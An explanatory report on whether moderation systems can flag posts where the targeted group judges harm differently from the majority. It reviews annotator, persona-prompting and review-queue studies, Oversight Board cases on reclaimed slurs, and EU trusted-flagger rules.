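A developer could also collect the ratings in two stages. When a single in-group annotator dissents, the developer would ask more members of the group to rate the post. The decision should rest on the new ratings alone, because the post was picked for its first rating and including it would exaggerate the gap. For instance, if four more gay annotators rated the joke 0, 0, 1 and 0, including the first annotator's 3 would raise the average from 0.25 to 0.8.

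Single in-group ratings are much more useful when a developer combines them across similar posts. Suppose 20 jokes contain the same coded term, and each has one rating from a different gay annotator and four from straight annotators. If s is 1, the standard error of the average gap across the 20 jokes is 0.25, so a true gap of 1.5 points would be easy to detect. The developer still couldn't be sure about any one joke, but would have good evidence that gay and straight annotators read the term differently.

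## Whether models can predict dissent they have rarely seen

No platform can collect ten in-group ratings for every new post, so a flag for new posts has to rely on predictions. The model has to learn from the few in-group annotators in its training data and be right about the posts where they differ from everyone else. For the joke about gay people, a model trained mostly on ratings of 0 and 1 for similar jokes would have to predict a 3.

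### Annotators who often disagree with others

Having few ratings from an annotator is a different problem from having unusual ones. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) measured both in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*. They trained 15 algorithms on 46 English datasets about hate speech, politeness, humour, emotion and other subjects, then tested them on ratings they had held back. The algorithms included simple averages, methods used to recommend films, and versions of Davani and colleagues' model with a separate output for each annotator.

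The researchers gave each annotator two scores:

- Disagreement is the share of a text's other annotators who gave a different rating, averaged over the texts the annotator rated.
- Sparsity is the share of the dataset's texts that the annotator did not rate.

In the joke example (0, 0, 1, 0 and 3), the gay annotator's disagreement is 100%, because none of the other four gave a 3. The annotator who gave a 1 also scores 100%, since the measure ignores how far apart the ratings are.

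They then fitted this regression:

error = α + 0.025 × disagreement + 0.001 × sparsity + γ × test ratings + ε

The error is the mean squared error divided by the square of the scale's range. α differs for each pairing of algorithm and dataset, so the regression compares annotators only with others in the same dataset. The third term adjusts for the log of the number of an annotator's ratings in the test, and ε is the residual. Disagreement, sparsity and test ratings are in standard deviations.

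The algorithms clearly did worse on people who disagree more with others (the 95% confidence interval for the disagreement coefficient is 0.016 to 0.033). On a scale from 0 to 4, one standard deviation more disagreement adds 0.025 × 16 = 0.4 to the mean squared error. If a typical annotator's mean squared error is 1, this raises it to 1.4, and its square root, the typical error, grows from 1 point to about 1.2. The result held when the researchers left out any one family of algorithms.

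Part of this effect comes from people who click at random. They often disagree with others, and no algorithm can predict their labels. The regression can't separate them from people who consistently see something that others miss.

The interval for sparsity runs from −0.001 to 0.003, which includes zero and rules out a large effect. Asking the same gay annotators to rate more posts may therefore not improve the predictions much. But Lowmanstone and colleagues did not test this by removing ratings and retraining, and they acknowledge that something else could explain the pattern. They also measured how much each person contributed, not how many people came from each group, so recruiting more gay annotators could still help.

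The algorithms learned from past ratings and had no demographic information, so the study doesn't show that they predict gay annotators' ratings worse than others'. As in the studies of demographic traits, averaging over all posts could also hide failures on the few posts about gay people. If a gay annotator disagrees with 20% of the other raters on most posts and with all of them on the 3% about gay people, his disagreement score is 22%, and he would look ordinary even if the model predicted his ratings wrong on all the posts about gay people.

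On HateXplain, Muhumuza and colleagues found that about 70% of their classifiers' predictions on disputed posts matched the majority label and 30% matched a dissenting annotator. These figures seem to leave out predictions that matched no annotator, since accuracy on these posts was below 60%. The figures show little ability to predict either side, although Muhumuza and colleagues describe the models as strongly aligned with the majority. Copying one of the three annotators at random would match the majority about 67% of the time on posts that split two to one.

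### Asking a language model to answer as a member of the group

A large language model is trained on a great deal of text by and about gay people, which might make up for the shortage of gay annotators. Persona prompting is meant to draw on this training by assigning the model an identity before it rates a post.

Gajewska, Derbent and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness in NLP*, tried this on 1,200 statements from ToxiGen, about 200 for each of six target groups. ToxiGen is a dataset of toxic and harmless sentences about minorities that GPT-3 generated and crowdworkers labelled. In the simpler version, they told Gemini 2.0 Flash in the prompt that it was a Muslim data annotator, for example. The out-group persona was white, Catholic, straight or male, depending on the target group.

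Each cell below gives the result for the in-group persona, the out-group persona and no persona, in that order. F1 is macro-averaged and ranges from 0 to 1.

| Target group | F1 | Hateful statements missed (%) | Harmless statements flagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 0.763 / 0.755 / 0.795 | 42.2 / 44.4 / 33.3 | 5.5 / 4.6 / 8.3 |
| Mexicans | 0.585 / 0.563 / 0.639 | 69.9 / 72.8 / 62.1 | 3.1 / 3.1 / 3.1 |
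| Muslims | 0.648 / 0.635 / 0.715 | 58.6 / 61.3 / 47.8 | 5.1 / 4.0 / 5.1 |
| Jews | 0.631 / 0.627 / 0.656 | 60.2 / 60.2 / 49.5 | 8.6 / 9.7 / 17.4 |
| LGBTQ people | 0.639 / 0.574 / 0.669 | 64.9 / 74.5 / 59.6 | 1.9 / 1.0 / 2.8 |
| Women | 0.681 / 0.623 / 0.756 | 59.8 / 68.5 / 45.7 | 1.8 / 1.8 / 3.5 |

The in-group persona beat the out-group persona for all six groups, but often by very little. For statements about Black people, the difference in missed hate is about two statements out of 90. Gemini did best without a persona for every group in this table, although Gajewska and colleagues write that results without a persona typically fall between those of the two personas.

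Gemini called fewer statements hateful with either persona than with none. Where the target group was LGBTQ people, the error rates imply that it called about 35 of the 199 statements hateful with the LGBTQ persona, 25 with the straight persona and 41 with no persona. A flag that compared the LGBTQ persona with the straight one would suggest that the group sees more hate than outsiders do, but a flag that compared it with the answers given without a persona would suggest that the group sees less.

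A more elaborate version searched Wikipedia for background on each statement and used it to write a biography for the persona, such as a devout Catholic woman in a small rural town. With Gemini, this raised the average F1 from 0.66 to 0.74 for in-group personas and from 0.63 to 0.71 for out-group ones. Since both rose by the same amount, the background information may have helped more than the identity did. The out-group persona now did better than the in-group one on statements about Black people and Mexicans. With GPT-4.1-mini, the average was 0.67 for in-group personas and 0.66 for out-group ones.

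None of these scores shows that a persona rates text as real members of the group would. Gajewska and colleagues scored the answers against ToxiGen's crowd labels, so a persona that perfectly imitated the group's disagreement with the crowd would score lower for it. For example, if the persona caught an allusion the crowd had missed, its answer would count as a false alarm.

Some of the differences look more like caricature than insight. For example, the male persona failed to recognise "Women can't be trusted to do anything important" as hateful, though actual men need no special knowledge to understand that sentence.

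### Comparing personas with real annotators

In *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026) compared 23 open-weight models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, against real people. The offensiveness task used 1,500 Reddit comments with 12,489 ratings from 251 annotators. For each comment, they compared the probabilities a model gave to the five possible ratings with the ratings a group's members had given.

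Their score is based on how far probability would have to move to make the two distributions match, and a perfect match scores 1. Suppose half of the Black annotators choose the lowest rating and half choose the next one up, while the model puts all its probability on the lowest. Half of the model's probability has to move one step, which is a distance of 0.5. The largest possible distance on this scale is 4, so the score is 1 − 0.5/4 = 0.875.

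Without a persona, instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests, matched White annotators better than Black annotators by an average of 0.047. Telling these models to answer as a Black annotator lowered the match with Black annotators' offensiveness ratings by 0.074, equivalent to moving another 30% of the probability one step in the wrong direction. The match also fell by 0.035 for women and for Asian annotators, and by 0.087 for Black women.

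The persona often changed the rating by the wrong amount. The table shows the offensiveness results converted to points on the five-point scale. Base models are the same models before instruction tuning.

| Group | Real difference from the average annotator | Change from persona, instruction-tuned models | Change from persona, base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.21 | +0.32 | +0.02 |
| White | −0.07 | −0.10 | −0.28 |
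| Asian | −0.01 | +0.04 | −0.12 |
| Women | +0.01 | +0.16 | −0.10 |
| Men | +0.02 | −0.02 | −0.18 |

Instruction-tuned models exaggerated Black annotators' tendency to find comments more offensive, and predicted a similar tendency for women that women's actual ratings did not show. Base models matched the groups better with a persona, but mainly because they had been rating comments too harshly and most personas lowered their ratings. On a politeness task, where the models' ratings were generally too low, raising them improved the match, even though only five of eleven personas moved ratings in the direction the group actually differed.

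Changes of this size would rarely be enough on their own to cross a target-group flag's one-point threshold. But they would push borderline posts over it, nearly always towards the conclusion that the group sees more harm. A general increase also doesn't show which posts the group objects to.

The in-group ratings in this test are sparse. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (2023) reports that, of what appear to be the same 1,500 comments, only 1,003 have ratings from Black annotators and 708 from Asian annotators. Occhipinti and colleagues checked that differences in the number of raters did not explain their main comparisons. But the comments were not specifically about the groups in question, and the personas did not cover sexual orientation or religion. Larger models might do better, although size had almost no correlation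 with how much a persona helped (r = 0.016).

The results are somewhat better on Kumar and colleagues' toxicity ratings. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) gave five small models every combination of eight facts about an annotator. They measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large errors more than small ones. For Mistral-7B, agreement rose from 0.276 with no facts to 0.323 with LGBTQ status and political affiliation. Four of the five models improved with one to three facts, and none did best with all eight.

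Eight facts can be combined in 255 ways, so the best combination will probably beat the baseline partly by luck. The gains may also come from the model learning that certain people are stricter in general. Kumar and colleagues had already found that LGBTQ participants gave higher toxicity ratings across all comments.

Sarumi, Welch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* that models labelling hate speech and abuse used only some of the demographic facts in their personas. Their results also suggest that the models' answers drift towards an aggregate view even when the prompt asks for a personal one. If so, using personas would tend to hide the differences that flagging is meant to find.

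Giving a language model a persona can even reverse a difference found among people. Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) surveyed 293 students and staff about 20 posts and recorded their Myers–Briggs personality types in *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?*. People of "feeling" types tended to label more posts as hate speech, whereas language models were more confident in that label when given "thinking" personas. Although personality type is not group membership, the result is another reason to compare a persona's labels with those of the people it is meant to represent.

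### Asking a language model how much people will disagree

A model could also predict how much annotators disagree without imitating any of them. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested this in 60 setups on hate speech, emotion and chatbot preferences. They compared ordinary chat models, the same models told to reason step by step, and DeepSeek-R1 models, which had learned to reason at length from problems with checkable answers. The models had 8 to 671 billion parameters.

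On posts where people disagreed sharply, the R1 models beat the ordinary ones in only 18% of comparisons. Longer reasoning did not reliably help the R1 models, but step-by-step reasoning improved the ordinary ones. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases where the two kinds of model made different predictions. They found that the R1 models' outputs mostly discussed the annotation guidelines, as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the ordinary models' outputs gave more weight to differences in people's backgrounds.

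Models predicted disagreement better when researchers asked them what share of annotators would choose a label than when researchers asked for the most likely label ten times and counted the answers. A model may give the same answer all ten times even when it could have estimated that 40% of annotators would disagree.

Human ratings were still useful. On a random sample from the Gab Hate Corpus, a small model trained on annotators' votes predicted the variance with a correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.46 for the best language model setup. But on the corpus's sharply disputed posts, the best language model setup came closer to the actual split.

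*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tried to predict disagreement from six general features of a text, such as hedging. Only length was significantly associated with disagreement among human coders. The paper suggests that predicting disagreement requires attention to the boundaries specific to each task. For hate speech, these would include the line between a stereotype and a direct attack.

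Even a good prediction of variance would handle lone dissenters poorly, as the overall-disagreement flag does. Ni and colleagues built their sharply disputed sample from posts with at least two dissenters, because a single dissenting label was more likely to be a mistake. That rule would have excluded the joke about gay people, which had only one dissenter.

### Language models as raters of hate speech

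In their comparison of language models with human annotators, Sachdeva and Boudol also found close agreement about which comments were more hateful than others (a rank correlation of 0.92). The models differed more in how readily they judged a comment hateful. Across 33 models, the more capable ones tended to do so less readily (r = 0.52), which brought them closer to the median human annotator.

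That line shifted significantly with the target in 82 of 126 combinations of model and target group, so a flag should compare a language model's in-group prediction with the same model's prediction of the average rating, not with human annotators' actual average. Biases that affect both predictions equally then cancel out, leaving only the effect of the persona.

Prompt wording can shift ratings as much as a real difference between groups of annotators. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of their questions, GPT-OSS 120B's odds of choosing a more hateful answer fell by a factor of 1.84, a larger change than the typical Black annotator's lean on comments about Black people (1.42). Question order significantly affected only four of the nine models, all among the less capable.

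The study compared the models with human annotators in general, so it doesn't show whether a model can predict how gay people rate comments about gay people.

### A direct test of the flag

None of these studies measures how many target-group flags are right. A direct test could work as follows:

1. Take a random sample of posts about one group from an ordinary feed, and add posts that members of the group expect to be contentious. Report the two sets separately, since only the random sample can show how often flags would be right in practice.
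2. Get about 20 ratings per post from the target group and 20 from other people. With the spread in the earlier illustration, that many ratings make nearly all one-point gaps in the averages real ones.
3. Hide all of these ratings, and make sure that neither the posts nor the annotators appear in the training data.
4. Have the system identify the target, predict both averages and flag the post if they differ by at least a point.
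5. Calculate precision and recall separately for posts on which the group sees more harm and posts on which it sees less.

The last step matters because a combined score can hide that a system predicts disagreement in only one direction. Suppose 1,000 posts include 40 on which gay annotators see more harm than the majority does and 30 on which they see less.

| Direction | Real gaps | Flags | Correct flags | Precision | Recall |
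|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group sees more harm | 40 | 60 | 24 | 40% | 60% |
| Group sees less harm | 30 | 10 | 3 | 30% | 10% |
| Combined | 70 | 70 | 27 | 39% | 39% |

This system would find most of the posts that hurt gay readers but almost none of the harmless ones that the majority wrongly calls offensive. A persona that raises every rating could produce this pattern.

Three comparisons would show where any success comes from. The first is with an overall-disagreement flag that marks the same number of posts. The second is with a persona from an unrelated group. If a Muslim persona predicts gay annotators' dissent as well as a gay persona does, the model is not using knowledge about gay people. The third is with the rating of a single real gay annotator, which is the cheapest alternative to a prediction. The test should also count posts where the system names the wrong target, which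 Fleisig and colleagues' error figures leave out.

The number of ratings needed is manageable. If gaps in each direction occur on 3% of posts, finding 100 of each takes about 3,300 posts and 133,000 ratings, roughly a third of what Goyal and colleagues collected. With 100 real gaps, a measured recall of 50% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

Collecting ratings in stages would be cheaper, since Zhang and Çöltekin point out that controversial items often need more annotators than others. Every post could start with five ratings from each side, and those with a possible gap would get the full 40. A random sample of the remaining posts would also need 40, or the test would miss gaps that did not appear in the first few ratings.

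The Measuring Hate Speech corpus could support a pilot. It has 70 reference comments with more than 200 ratings each, and it records the annotators' identities. If a tenth of the annotators were gay, each comment would have about 20 ratings from gay people. But 70 comments are too few to include many about any one group.

The test posts should also be newer than the training data. A model may predict how gay annotators react to a slur it has seen many times but fail on a coded term that appeared last month. Majority labels are also most likely to be wrong on such new terms.

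## What the flags cost and gain in content moderation

Whether a platform should use a target-group flag depends on the flag's precision and recall and on what happens to flagged posts. A flag that is right a quarter of the time could be well worth using if each mistake costs a few cents, but harmful if each mistake removes someone's post.

### Four uses for a flag

| Use | If the flag marks a post wrongly | If the flag misses a post |
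|---|---|---|
| Choosing posts for more ratings | The developer pays for ratings that change nothing | A doubtful label stays in the dataset |
| Cleaning training labels | Automatic relabelling turns a correct label into a wrong one | The classifier keeps learning from a wrong label |
| Routing live posts to people | A reviewer loses time, and the post may have to wait | A wrong decision stands while people are reading the post |
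| Auditing a policy | The audit overstates the disagreement | The audit understates it |

A wrong flag does the least harm when it only prompts more ratings. Kumar and colleagues paid annotators a dollar for twenty ratings, so at that rate ten more ratings of a joke would cost about 50 cents. If one flag in four is right, the developer would pay about $2 for each real disagreement found between gay annotators and the majority. Gay annotators are harder to recruit, so the actual price would be higher, but probably still affordable.

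Cleaning labels is riskier if the developer changes them automatically. One wrong label among 100,000 does little damage, but a flagging method is likely to repeat its mistakes. Some language models exaggerate how offensive a group finds comments when they answer as a member of that group. If a developer relabelled posts using those answers, the classifier could learn to treat friendly posts about gay people as offensive across the whole platform. Developers can avoid most of this risk by collecting ratings from real people before changing a label.

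An audit looks at totals, for instance how often gay users would disagree with a platform's decisions on posts containing a certain word. The flag's mistakes don't cancel out in these totals. If q is the true share of posts with real divergence, then

share flagged = recall × q + false-flag rate × (1 − q)

If 5% of posts should be flagged, a flag with a recall of 60% and a false-flag rate of 10% marks 12.5% of posts, two and a half times the true share. An auditor who knows both rates can recover the true share as (12.5 − 10) / (60 − 10) = 5%. But if the false-flag rate is really 12%, the flag marks 14.4% of posts, and an auditor who still assumes 10% will estimate the share at 8.8%. Audits aren't urgent, so there is time to collect real in-group ratings on a random sample of posts, which is safer.

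### A day's queue

Reviewers have much less time to check live posts. Suppose a platform gets 100,000 posts a day, and the target group disagrees with the majority on 5% of them. A loose flag catches 60% of those posts and wrongly marks 10% of the other 95,000. A strict flag catches 40% and wrongly marks 3%. Each review takes two minutes.

| | Loose flag | Strict flag |
|---|---|---|
| Posts with real divergence flagged | 3,000 | 2,000 |
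| Other posts flagged | 9,500 | 2,850 |
| Total sent to review | 12,500 | 4,850 |
| Share of flags that are right | 24% | 41% |
| Review time | 417 hours | 162 hours |

A random sample of 12,500 posts would contain only 625 with real divergence, so even the loose flag uses reviewers' time much better than random selection. But moving from the strict flag to the loose one adds 7,650 reviews and finds only 1,000 more posts with real divergence, so just 13% of the additional flags are correct.

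A real gap also doesn't mean the platform made the wrong decision, since its policy may allow a joke that gay readers find degrading. Suppose reviewers change the decision on a third of the posts with real gaps and on none of the others. The strict flag then takes about 15 minutes of review per changed decision. Each additional change from the loose flag takes about 46 minutes, and reviewers might do more good spending that time on appeals.

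The 5% is a guess. Most posts on an ordinary feed aren't about any group, so the true share could be much lower. At 1%, the loose flag would still send 10,500 posts to review, and fewer than 6% of its flags would be right. Running the flag only on posts that seem to mention a group would help, though it would miss jokes that only allude to one.

Reviewers may also fall behind. With 300 hours a day, they can review 9,000 of the loose flag's 12,500 posts. After a week, 24,500 posts would be waiting, which is nearly three days' work. If flagged posts stay up while they wait, a degrading joke may reach most of its audience before anyone reviews it. If the platform hides them, it hides 9,500 posts a day on which the group and the majority don't really differ. A reasonable compromise is to leave the classifier's decision in place and review the most widely read posts first.

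### Posts that classifiers get confidently wrong

Many platforms already send some posts to people, so a target-group flag has to compete for places in an existing queue. Kivlichan and colleagues' *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* compared two ways of filling a queue of limited size. One sends the comments with the highest predicted toxicity. The other sends the comments with the highest uncertainty, calculated as

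uncertainty = p × (1 − p)

where p is the predicted probability that the comment is toxic. Uncertainty is greatest, at 0.25, when p is one half.

The researchers trained classifiers on comments from Wikipedia discussions. They then tested them on more of these and on a million comments from news sites, to imitate a platform where topics and slang differ from the training data. People could review between 0.1% and 20% of the comments. The accuracy of the classifier and the reviewers together is

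combined accuracy = classifier's accuracy + α × e

where α is the share of comments that people review and e is the share of those that the classifier got wrong. For example, if the classifier is right about 95% of comments, and people review 5% of them, of which the classifier got 30% wrong, the combined accuracy is 96.5%.

Ranking comments by uncertainty consistently gave better overall results than ranking them by toxicity, although ranking by toxicity sometimes found more mistakes per review when reviewers could check a large share of the comments. On the Wikipedia comments, changing the ranking rule helped more than any change to the model did.

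The formula assumes that reviewers are always right, and Kivlichan and colleagues didn't test real moderators. If reviewers in the example are right 80% of the time, they fix most of the classifier's mistakes but also overturn a fifth of its correct decisions, so the gain shrinks from 1.5 percentage points to 0.5. If they are right only 70% of the time, the gain disappears, because they do no better on these comments than the classifier did.

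Selecting posts for review by uncertainty also misses the posts for which a target-group flag would be most useful. Kivlichan and colleagues warn that classifiers can be confidently wrong about reclaimed words and counter-speech, which is speech that challenges hate. If a classifier gives a post with a reclaimed slur a 98% probability of being toxic, its uncertainty is only 0.02, so a reviewer is unlikely to see the post. Villate-Castillo and colleagues' conformal review rule has much the same weakness. A target-group flag could catch the post if the group was predicted to find it harmless. Reserving part of the review queue for target-group flags therefore makes sense if enough of them turn out to be right.

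### Five reviews of one post

Sending a post to a person helps only if that person understands it. The Oversight Board reviews Meta's moderation decisions and can overturn them. The Oversight Board's *Reclaiming Arabic words* (2022) concerns an Instagram account about queer Arab culture, which posted pictures of words that people use to insult effeminate men. The caption explained that the aim was to reclaim the words. Meta's policy allows slurs that people use about themselves or in an empowering way, but its moderators kept changing the decision:

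1. A user reported the post for nudity, and a moderator left it up.
2. Another user reported it for sexual solicitation, and a second moderator removed it as hate speech.
3. The author appealed, and a third moderator restored it.
4. Someone reported it as hate speech, and a fourth moderator removed it again.
5. The author appealed again, and a fifth moderator upheld the removal.

The reviewers all spoke fluent Arabic, and three of their five decisions were wrong. Meta restored the post because an employee happened to notice the removal and asked an internal team to look at it. The Oversight Board points out that this is much less likely to happen for posts that aren't in English or that come from groups with few members among Meta's staff.

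Meta couldn't explain the mistakes because it doesn't ask moderators to record their reasons. The Board suspected that the guidance was inadequate, partly because Meta gave it to Arabic-speaking moderators in English. If a target-group flag had sent the post to a sixth moderator with the same guidance, that moderator might well have removed it again. A flag would be more useful if it showed the reviewer which group the post seems to concern, whether that group probably sees more or less harm than the majority, and which exceptions might apply. Reviewers should also record their reasons, so that the platform can distinguish missing knowledge from disagreement with the policy.

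The case also bears on who counts as an expert. Fluency wasn't enough, and the Oversight Board wants Meta to consult the minorities that slurs target, country by country. A gay reviewer would still need to know the local words and the exceptions in the policy. The best reviewer understands both the post and the policy. If nobody does, two people can review the post together, one explaining what it means and the other applying the rule.

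### Missed abuse and removed in-group speech

Meta has continued to remove in-group speech by mistake. Meta acknowledges one such error in *Reclaimed Term in Drag Performance* (2025), involving a drag performer who used a slur about themselves. The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) covers five more posts, including an interview with a drag queen in Greece and a video about a 19th-century Indian revolutionary whose name includes a caste term that Dalit communities have reclaimed. Meta restored all five after the Board asked about them. In the Board's *Post Honoring Lesbian Relationships*, Meta had removed one image from a set of nine even though the slur appeared only in two of the others.

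The Board chooses its cases, so they can't show how common these mistakes are. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts wrongful removals at less than 0.1%, but as a share of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content produced on Facebook and Instagram in a quarter rather than of removals. If the total were 200 billion, the figure would allow for up to 200 million wrongful removals. It would also hardly change if Meta wrongly removed every post containing a particular reclaimed word. In its Arabic decision, the Board argues that Meta must consider how its enforcement affects particular marginalised groups as well as how it performs overall. The Board has also asked Meta to publish accuracy figures that people can compare across languages and regions, but Meta had not shared them by the June 2026 decision.

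A target-group flag could help with appeals against these removals, where the author may have explained what the post means. If a model predicts that the target group would find the post much less harmful than the majority does, the platform could move the appeal up the queue. The Oversight Board has recommended prioritizing human review for appeals that invoke an exception to the policy, and reported that Meta was still studying whether this was feasible.

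Leniency also has drawbacks. Someone outside the group can post a slur and call it reclaimed, and it may be impossible to tell from the text alone who is speaking. Members of the group may also disagree about a reclaimed word, as the annotators in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* did. When the Board consulted LGBTQ organisations and Arabic speakers about the Arabic post, it heard that some people will take such words as slurs whatever the speaker intends.

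A platform therefore needs separate thresholds for the two directions. It might send a post to review if the group's predicted rating is at least one point above the majority's, or if the classifier is about to remove the post and the group's predicted rating is at least half a point below. The right thresholds depend on how harmful the platform considers each mistake and on the flag's accuracy in each direction, which nobody has measured.

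### How Meta and EU law divide the work

No platform is known to use target-group flags, but platforms disclose too little about how they route posts to rule it out. Meta has publicly described a different approach, in which AI takes over much of the review itself.

Meta (2026) announced in March that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its rules and rely less on outside moderation companies. People would still make the most critical decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police. By June, the company said that AI did half of its content review, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. Meta hoped to replace more than 90% of the review workload by the end of the year, but only for certain formats, according to The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with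 AI* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

Meta says that its new systems can adapt to niche subcultures, regional code words and slang. If so, they might recognise allusions that most human moderators would miss. But the early results it published cover scams, impersonation, stolen accounts and sexual solicitation, not hate speech or reclaimed slurs.

Accounts conflict on how the change has gone. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reports that Meta employees told the Guardian in November that the AI struggles with nuance, especially in languages other than English, and that the remaining staff work in "skeleton teams". Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations. Both accounts could be accurate. If posts that depend on community knowledge make up 1% of the total, a system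 could make twice as many mistakes as people on those posts and still make fewer overall.

A smaller human workforce makes the loose flag harder to justify, since its 417 hours of review a day would need about 70 people working six hours each, compared with 27 for the strict flag. A smaller workforce also makes a good flag more valuable, because the platform has to choose more carefully which posts its reviewers see.

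Article 20 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) bars platforms from deciding users' complaints about moderation by automated means alone and requires qualified staff to supervise the decisions. It doesn't require those staff to belong to the group a post is about or to know its language well. All the moderators in the Arabic case were human, so this kind of rule would not by itself have prevented the mistakes.

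The Act also gives certain organisations a faster route for reporting illegal content. National regulators accredit these "trusted flaggers" for a particular area. According to *Understanding the Emerging Role of Trusted Flaggers* (2026), an organisation must show competence, independence from platforms, and accurate and objective reporting, and it can lose its status if its reports are inaccurate. Platforms must prioritise its reports but must still check whether the content is illegal. Pisonero Hernández, in *European Commission seeks contributions on draft guidelines on trusted flaggers*, counts more than 70 such organisations.

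This is a useful model for expert review because it ties expertise to a record of accurate reports instead of to one person's identity, and the organisation can protect its members' names. But trusted flaggers report illegal content, and the joke about gay people may be legal. They also have no special route for getting a harmless post restored. A platform that wanted help with both would have to make its own arrangements. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines* reports 47 existing voluntary schemes, 31 of which platforms run themselves.

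### What in-group reviewers take on

Expert review by members of the target group means asking people to read abuse of people like themselves. If a tenth of the loose flag's queue is about gay people, that is 1,250 posts a day, or about 42 hours of work. Seven gay reviewers working six hours a day would each read about 180 posts daily. Many would be harmless, because most of the flags are wrong, but the reviewers would have to read them to find out. If each person were limited to one hour a day, the work would require 42 reviewers.

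Muhumuza and colleagues recommend that annotators from targeted communities label content about those communities, but warn that repeated exposure to slurs and threats is psychologically harmful, especially when the pay is poor. They regard fair pay, voluntary participation, clear content warnings and mental health support as the minimum. They didn't measure the harm to annotators or test whether these protections reduce it. For a moderator with an ordinary employment contract, participation is voluntary only if they can refuse this work without losing hours or pay.

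The strict flag reduces the workload to 485 posts a day, or 16 hours of review. Precision therefore matters for the reviewers' welfare as well as the budget. Grouping similar posts would reduce the workload further, because one decision about a coded term could apply to hundreds of near-identical posts.

Moderators could also lose privacy. If a platform sends posts about gay people only to gay moderators, anyone who can see the assignments can tell who is gay. In some countries that could put a moderator in danger. Letting moderators of any identity sign up by topic would hide this, but the platform would then know less about whose views it was getting.

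Fleisig and colleagues warn that detailed information about annotators may make it possible to identify them, and mention differential privacy as a possible protection. This method adds random noise to published results so that nobody can tell whether they include a particular person's answers. It suits audits, which average many ratings, better than flags, which average only a few. On a scale from 0 to 4, one person can change an average of 200 ratings by at most 0.02, so a little noise is enough to hide their answers. With only five ratings, one person can change the average by up to 0.8, and enough noise to hide that would make a one-point threshold nearly meaningless.

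Tokenism is also a risk. A platform could hire one gay reviewer, ignore most of that person's objections, and still tell the public that gay people review its decisions. Fleisig and colleagues suggest delegating some decisions to community stakeholders, which would give them actual power. If the platform keeps the final say, it could at least publish how often it overrules in-group reviewers and why.

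Fleisig and colleagues also note that broad demographic categories can leave out smaller subgroups, and that different groups may share expertise because their experiences overlap. The Arabic slurs, for example, target men with effeminate mannerisms, so a straight man who has heard them all his life may understand them better than a lesbian does. A system that only looked for "LGBTQ" reviewers would choose her and exclude him.

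### Posts about two groups, and attempts to game the flag

One of the five posts in the June 2026 decision was a video of a rap battle. A Black rapper repeatedly used the N-word, and a white rapper answered with the same lines, replacing the N-word with "cracker". Meta eventually concluded that the slurs were self-referential. A target-group flag based only on a transcript wouldn't account for who was speaking, and would probably list both Black people and white people as targets.

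For such a post, the system that Fleisig and colleagues built would average the ratings of both groups, which could hide a sharp disagreement between them. In a typical American pool, the two groups combined would also include most of the annotators, leaving few outsiders for comparison. Calculating a separate gap for each group would fix both problems. If the groups still disagree, a flag can mark the dispute, but the platform has to settle it under its policy.

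People may also try to manipulate the flags. The Arabic post's author said that homophobic trolls mass-reported the account's content. Meta told the Board that, for many violations including hateful conduct, it now relies more on user reports and less on automatic detection, which could make such campaigns more effective. False reports don't change the prediction of a flag that depends only on a post's text.

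But attackers could instead flood the queue with posts that name a group and are sure to trigger review. In the invented example, 5,000 such posts a day would double the strict flag's workload and delay reviews of real abuse. Attackers could also join the annotator pool, claim to be gay and rate friendly posts about gay people as offensive.

A platform could make these attacks harder by merging near-identical posts, limiting how many posts one account can send to the queue, and checking new annotators against established ones. An annotator who disagrees with the rest of the group may be an impostor or may belong to a subgroup that the pool barely represents, so the platform should look for coordinated behaviour before excluding anyone.

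### Letting users filter for themselves

Another approach is to moderate posts differently for each user. *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* proposes PRISM, a system that learns which posts each user wants to hide. It gives every user a threshold for each of ten aspects of a post, such as insult, dehumanisation and violence. When the user hides a post, the system lowers the thresholds that were too lenient, and when the user leaves a severe post visible, it raises thresholds.

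For each new post, a "manager" program chooses one to three language-model "experts" in sociology, linguistics and psychology, and tells them what the user is sensitive to. If the experts disagree, another model can answer as the user would. A final model combines the answers into a decision to hide or show the post.

The researchers tested PRISM on 1,702 ratings by 100 annotators from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. The table gives each filter's macro F1.

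| Filter | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| One standard for all users | 61.8% |
| Personal profile, one language model | 74.5% |
| Personal profile, several language models (PRISM) | 81.5% |

Most of the improvement came from the personal profile. But the researchers chose roughly equal numbers of annotators from five levels of strictness, so very strict and very lenient people were probably more common in the study than among ordinary users. This would make a single standard look worse than it is. The researchers also report 80.5% for BERTweet, a conventional classifier with no personal profiles. That figure comes from an earlier study with a different test, so it isn't directly comparable with the filter's 61.8%, but it suggests that the filter was a weak baseline.

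PRISM also hides too much. It caught 750 of the 752 comments the annotators considered hateful, but hid about a third of those they considered neutral (311 of 950). The researchers defend this by arguing that seeing hateful content usually does more harm than missing harmless content. On an ordinary feed, where very little is hateful, nearly everything such a filter hid would be harmless. Gay users who rely on it could miss many posts by other gay people.

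Personal filters avoid some of the hardest problems with target-group flags. They don't require data on who is gay or what gay people think on average, and two gay users who disagree about a reclaimed slur can each get the filtering they want. They also need little training. In the test, a profile based on two ratings did better than the single standard.

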